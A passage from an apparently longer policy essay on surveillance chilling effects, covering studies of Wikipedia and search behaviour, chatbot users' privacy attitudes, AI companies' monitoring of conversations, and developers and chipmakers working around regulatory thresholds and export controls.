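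monthly views = a + b × month + c × (1 after the disclosures, 0 before) + d × months since the disclosures + error

Here *b* is the earlier trend, *c* the sudden change and *d* the change in trend. Penney excluded the article on Hamas from the main results, because two conflicts in Gaza had made its readership soar. The estimates were:

b = +41,421 views a month

c = −693,617 views, or about 24% of the May 2013 total

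b + d = 41,421 − 67,513 = −26,092 views a month

In these figures, which exclude the Hamas article, readership dropped suddenly and then kept shrinking. With that article included, the sudden drop was larger, but readership continued to grow afterwards. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on leaving the article out.

English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that month, which could account for more than half of the sudden drop. To isolate the rest, Penney compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles about domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. The sensitive articles lost about 26% and the others about 19%. The second drop was not statistically significant, but the gap is small. Correcting for the similarity between neighbouring months changed the drops to 25% and 7%, which is much better evidence that readers were avoiding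 the sensitive articles.

Another difficulty is that the Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, so interest in terrorism was probably unusually high just before the disclosures. This would steepen the earlier trend and exaggerate the break. If Penney's two trend lines are extended to August 2014, the estimated effect of the disclosures is a loss of nearly half of these articles' readers. Fear of the NSA seems unlikely to explain a loss that large.

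Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the same period. They had raters judge 282 search terms by how much trouble each might cause with the government or a friend, then followed the terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. American searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%. Marthews, who ran a privacy advocacy group, had expected an effect, but Tucker, a professor at MIT, had not expected one. Wittes (2014) published Tucker's summary of the study in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

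In *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2014) accepted that the change was real but small. He pointed out that searches on other embarrassing subjects had fallen by a similar amount. He wrote that either something else was responsible or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for pornography. He also said that the effect appeared only in the United States, whereas Tucker reported that foreign users had cut back on both government-sensitive terms and personal ones such as "eating disorder".

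The fall may not have lasted long. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that the Google searches returned to their normal pace after a few months. If so, the searchers reacted to alarming news and then forgot it or got used to it, which looks more like fear than normalisation. Penney nevertheless believes surveillance has more lasting effects. In an interview described in Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), he said it was shaping "the baseline of how we live". That would be normalisation, but page-view counts cannot establish it.

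### What do experiments find?

An experiment can randomly assign reminders of surveillance, so that other events in the same month don't distort the comparison. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), sent 827 Swiss internet users a notification and a short news article every three days for six weeks. At each of 19 prompts, a participant had a 70% chance of receiving a version that mentioned the collection of personal data. In one pair of articles about abortion bans in American states, the ordinary version reported a new ban, and the other described women deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used against them.

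After participants read about data collection, their comfort with giving an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information fell by 13%, and the odds that they would disclose something personal fell by 23%. For someone with a 50% chance of feeling comfortable searching, a 13% fall in the odds lowers that chance to about 47%.

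These effects are small, and the articles may have caused some of them by describing a specific danger. The average feeling of being watched rose only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of five. But all the participants already lived with constant data collection, so the experiment could measure only the effect of an extra reminder. In follow-up discussions, some participants said they censored themselves more in daily life than in the study because they trusted the university.

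A reminder of surveillance also had a modest effect under an authoritarian government, where people have more to fear. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, in which a reminder of government surveillance reduced answers to sensitive questions by about three percentage points. Assuring some participants of their privacy made no difference. If the same is true of chatbots, a company that has frightened its users may not be able to win them back with a reassuring notice.

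Some studies have found no chilling effect. Festic and colleagues cite an experiment in which 500 Austrian students learned about data collection but did not become more cautious. They also cite a survey in Hong Kong, where opponents of the government feared a new security law more than others did but became more politically active, which suggests that being watched can make some people defiant.

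### Do chatbot users hold back?

None of these studies involved chatbots. Chatbot users may have more reason for caution than search engine users, because their conversations are longer, are usually tied to an account, and may describe their lives in detail. But people seem very willing to confide in chatbots.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* reports Pew Research Center figures. About half of American adults use chatbots, compared with a third in 2024, although Pew reworded the question. One in ten adults uses them for emotional support. About seven in ten expect AI to make personal information less secure, so many people apparently use chatbots despite expecting a loss of privacy.

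Surveys by companies that sell privacy products also suggest that people confide in chatbots despite worrying about privacy. DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, published in June 2026, found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. TechRadar's *We are telling AI chatbots our biggest secrets* reports that in a British survey by Proton, which sells its own chatbot, two-thirds of users had discussed a sensitive subject and almost as many feared that companies would use their conversations to profile them. Both companies benefit when people worry about privacy, so their figures warrant some caution. But *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, an academic survey experiment by Tran, Lu and colleagues with 300 American ChatGPT users, also found a "stark disconnect between user concerns and behavior".

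The chatbot's manner may help explain the gap. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, a qualitative study from October 2026, describes someone who talked to a chatbot at length about a father's death and felt that it understood. Almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. A few typed instead of speaking because they thought they would reveal less.

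These findings count against a large chilling effect among current users, but surveys of users leave out anyone who has already been frightened off. Many users also may not know that employees can read flagged conversations or that companies sometimes call the police. Foucault's prisoners supervise themselves because they can see the tower and know they may be watched, a reason that users who have never heard of human review don't have. Chatbot monitoring could therefore become more inhibiting as people learn about it.

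AI companies could test this with data they already hold. OpenAI's role in the Tumbler Ridge case became public in February 2026, and its new referral figures followed in October. OpenAI could publish the weekly share of conversations about violence, suicide and unrelated subjects before and after those dates. Researchers could then apply Penney's method, using the unrelated subjects as a comparison. OpenAI would have to choose its categories in advance and keep them unchanged, since a change to the classifier could look like a change in what people ask.

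### Who stops asking for help?

People with mental-health problems may be harmed most if they stop confiding in chatbots. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combines an analysis of Reddit posts with a survey of 202 people who had recently had such problems. Most often, they had turned to AI because they feared that telling another person would burden their families, expose them to judgment, or set off consequences they could not control. Lack of access to professional care was not the main reason.

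A chatbot that may report its users loses some of that appeal. OpenAI refers users to the police only over threats to others, so a user who mentions suicide to ChatGPT should not normally receive a police visit, but they may not know or believe this. Someone seeking help for violent thoughts has even more reason to hesitate, because a reviewer could mistake those thoughts for a plan.

Users who gave up chatbots for fear of monitoring would not always be worse off. Survey participants who had thought about suicide in the past year were more likely than others to report that a chatbot had encouraged harm, made them dependent or destabilised them. They might be better off if they saw a doctor instead, but would probably be worse off if they turned to a less careful chatbot or to nobody. The survey did not follow people who gave up on chatbots, so it does not show which outcome is more common.

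The evidence on physical health is mostly about people's fears. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine women worried that the government might see their conversations about sexual and reproductive health. One imagined that an internet address could link a question about abortion to a person in Texas. Other participants did not consider the subject particularly risky. *CanaryBench* (2026) predicts that people may avoid asking for help if they think their questions could appear in published usage statistics, even without their names. It tests whether such statistics leak private details but does not measure whether anyone stops asking.

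Festic and colleagues found no consistent evidence that a reminder of data collection affected women, older people or people with less education more than others, although these groups were less comfortable with several online activities to begin with. Groups may differ mainly in what they risk. Asking about abortion is more dangerous in a state that prohibits it, and an immigrant who fears deportation has more reason than a citizen to avoid legal questions.

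Unequal exposure to surveillance can matter too. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's later book, cites an analysis of police drones in Chula Vista, California, which found that poorer neighbourhoods were more exposed to them. Penney argues strongly against surveillance throughout, and he has served as an unpaid expert witness for opponents of the NSA's programmes. His examples help identify people who may be at risk, but they do not show how common the harm is.

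Even a small effect would involve many people. Pew's figures imply that about a fifth of American chatbot users seek emotional support. If the same were true of a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, and 3% of those people stopped asking, the service would lose:

1,200,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 7.2 million people

The 3% comes from political questions in Kazakhstan, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a company should count the people who stay away as well as those its reviewers wrongly report.

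### Does monitoring prevent harm?

Companies can reasonably respond that some of the users inhibited by monitoring were planning serious harm. A would-be attacker who knows that a chatbot may report him might abandon the plan, or at least get no help with it. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. OpenAI's referral totals count only the people it reported, so they omit anyone who was deterred before giving it a reason to report them.

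Security cameras are a rough analogy for AI monitoring. Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas (2019) reviewed 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras, relative to similar places without them. The cameras worked best in car parks. They had no significant effect on violent crime, perhaps because people who commit it are often angry, drunk or indifferent to being caught. Many people who carry out massacres expect to die, so the threat of a police visit probably deters them less than it deters fraudsters.

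Monitoring may also lead people to run a smaller model on their own computers, where no company reads the conversation. Dangerous users would then be harder to find, but using a weaker model could still reduce what they can do. Foucault's theory explains this case poorly, because a person who changes software to avoid being watched has not absorbed the monitor's standard.

Monitoring can increase trust when users fear one another more than they fear the company. Penney's introduction describes a novelist who withdrew from the internet after an impersonator incited months of threats against her. A platform that caught the impersonator would have helped her speak. Citron and Penney (2019) surveyed internet users about laws against online harassment in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, and found signs that such laws would encourage people, especially women, to take part online.

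This argument works less well for a private chatbot, where other users cannot enter the conversation to harass someone, and users have to trust the company. In Proton's survey, 44% said they would share more if they had a firm guarantee that the company would not train AI on their conversations. That suggests that limiting what a company does with conversations could increase trust, but respondents were predicting their own behavior, and Proton sells such a guarantee.

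### Do developers stay below the thresholds?

Research on developers is much thinner than research on users. The clearest example of threshold avoidance in AI involves the design of chips. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the bureau replaced the test for link speed with rules based mainly on TPP, which covered the A800. Nvidia then designed the H20:

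H20 at 8 bits: 296 × 8 = 2,368 TPP

Nvidia's H20 chip had about 15% of the H100's total processing performance, well below the US export rule's new main limit of 4,800, but its fast memory made it very useful for running finished models. Nvidia's customers lost most of the processing speed that the rule measured but kept the fast memory, which it did not measure. A developer could respond to a limit on training compute in the same way.

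Such avoidance has shown up in statistics from other industries. French companies take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that the number of firms drops sharply at that size, because many had stopped growing just short of it. A researcher could look for a similar cluster of AI models trained with just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. But only a handful of developers train models of that size, and many of them keep their figures secret, so a cluster would be hard to distinguish from chance.

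A single model below the EU's compute threshold is weak evidence that the threshold changed its developer's behavior. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. But DeepSeek had strong reasons to save compute regardless of European law, because US export controls had made chips scarce in China.

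Developers are also more tempted to avoid a threshold when they are close to it. A developer that cuts a run from 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 0.99 × 10²⁵ operations avoids having to notify the European Commission and loses hardly any performance. A company that wants to train on 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have to cut its compute by 80% to stay below the American threshold, and its competitors would probably overtake it. Thresholds are therefore most likely to distort the choices of developers just behind the leaders.

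Those developers have ways to make up for the lost compute. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Such a gain would not apply to every task. But if a developer cut its training run and bought better data instead, the regulator would no longer be notified of the model, even though the model would be no weaker.

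### Does paperwork displace safety work?

Power's theory predicts that developers will learn to write good reports. Several AI laws encourage this. California's SB 53, for example, punishes large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, so their lawyers have reason to replace precise promises with vague ones. They might replace "We will test each model for biological risks before any employee uses it" with "We will conduct appropriate testing", which is almost impossible to break.

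A regulator may also receive too many reports. American financial institutions, including banks, casinos and money-transfer companies, filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Takáts (2011) argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that large fines for failing to report lead banks to report transactions they do not find suspicious, which makes the serious reports harder to find. This limits the case for raising fines until companies report. An AI company that faced a heavy fine for every missed threat could protect itself by sending the police thousands of conversations in which users were only angry.

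Measurement can also improve the work, even when staff manipulate the numbers. From 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. Many patients left in the last few minutes before the deadline, as Power would expect. Waiting time was easy to manipulate, but it was also connected to patients' survival. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimates that the target reduced deaths among affected patients by about 14%.

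An AI reporting duty could work the same way if the information it requires is closely enough tied to actual safety. A developer that has to tell officials how it uses unreleased models internally must first find out, whereas publishing a general statement of principles teaches it nothing new about its models. No one has yet properly measured how many hours safety researchers spend on compliance, or whether that time is taken from testing. Companies that complain about the burden should be able to provide these figures, since they know what their staff do.

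### The burden on small companies

The known compliance burden on the largest developers is small. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 reporting rule would take each of them a few hundred hours per year. A fixed amount of paperwork is a greater burden on a small company, since a five-person start-up that needs one employee to handle it full time has a fifth fewer people for other work.

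European privacy law provides some quantitative evidence. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied more than four million apps in Google's store. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of them to the General Data Protection Regulation, and found that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been abandoned or intrusive, so not every loss was necessarily harmful. The evidence also applies only loosely to AI laws, because the privacy law covers companies of nearly any size, while the main duties on AI developers start at a very high level of compute.

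Customer checks also apply to much smaller providers, including regional data centres that will never train a leading model. The cost of the checks does not fall with the size of the provider. Large cloud companies already have compliance departments and can spread the cost over many customers, so they may gain business from the checks even though they publicly oppose them.

The EU AI Act exempts openly released models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which spares most volunteers those duties. But a group that publishes a model's weights cannot see what people ask the copies, so it can't flag a conversation or close an account. If lawmakers required all model developers to monitor users, open developers could comply only by giving up open release. Placing the duty on whoever operates the chatbot would avoid this conflict, though it may still be too much for a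 volunteer who hosts a free service for a few hundred people.

### Do buyers turn to other suppliers?

Nvidia and other American companies often warn that strict rules will send customers to foreign competitors. They would lose sales if they were right, so they have reason both to study the question and to exaggerate. In 2024, Allison and Triolo, consultants who advise clients on technology policy, made a similar prediction about customer checks for cloud services. They thought the checks could strengthen politicians in Europe and elsewhere who wanted rules favouring domestic providers. Three American companies then held about two-thirds of the cloud market, which was worth roughly $180 billion. The government never finished the checks, so nobody could test the prediction.

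Supporters of the warning often cite U.S. export controls on satellites. In 1999 the United States began to control exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons, after American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches. European manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. The American share of the world market declined afterward. In 2013 Congress allowed the government to loosen most of the controls, though not for China.

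There is still disagreement about how much of that decline the controls caused. Demand for satellites collapsed with the telecommunications bust of the early 2000s, and European manufacturers had been improving anyway. The size of the decline also depends on whether the count includes satellites governments bought from their own industries. Satellite buyers could choose a European product of similar quality, whereas a data centre that rejects Nvidia today would usually have to accept slower chips or rewrite much of its software.

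One case in China suggests that tracking itself can put buyers off. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip and referred to American proposals for location tracking. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the chip. In October, Nvidia's chief executive said that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. But that fall mostly reflects American export bans and China's wish to support its own chipmakers, so it is poor evidence of how a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would respond to a location check.

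Those buyers have had little time to respond. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia announced its tracking requirement 11 days later. If demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, losing a customer won't reduce the company's sales, because another will buy the chips. Orders for Huawei's chips from countries that used to buy American ones would be a better early sign than Nvidia's sales that buyers are leaving, particularly if the customers have no Chinese owners.

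### Is this discipline?

Foucault's account of surveillance fits chatbot users better than it fits AI developers. A chatbot has a great many users, who cannot see one another or the reviewer. Each leaves a written record, and the company can use millions of these records to decide what counts as ordinary use. When OpenAI shows a ChatGPT user a warning, suspends them for a day and then lets them back, this is close to the gentle correction that interested Foucault more than harsh punishment did.

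Most users seem to confide in chatbots as if nobody were watching, and the experiments found small, immediate reactions to monitoring but no clear evidence of lasting change. China's rules come closer to the panopticon, in which people police themselves because they might be watched, since users there must prove who they are and know that the state forbids certain subjects. In the United States and Europe, chatbot monitoring could come to discipline users in this way, but researchers have not yet shown that it does.

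Some of the monitoring looks more like the control that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze described in *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990). He borrowed his collaborator Félix Guattari's image of a city where people open barriers with an electronic card, but a computer can refuse the card on a given day. The computer can restrict where people go without needing to change what they think. A company applies the same principle when it gives its strongest security tools only to verified customers or closes a banned user's accounts.

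The leading developers are in a very different position from Bentham's prisoners. Officials know them by name and receive their reports on fixed dates, and the companies agree in advance which employees an evaluator may meet. There are too few of them to produce a statistical norm. They also help write the standard they will have to meet, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their proposals to Congress. Power's theory better describes the risk with these companies, which is that they will satisfy the auditor without making their models safer.

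A start-up that rents 500 chips did not write the monitoring rules, does not know how its provider classifies its work, and may drop a lawful project for fear that it looks suspicious. If monitoring makes anyone in the AI industry more cautious, it will probably be small companies like this, which researchers have hardly studied.
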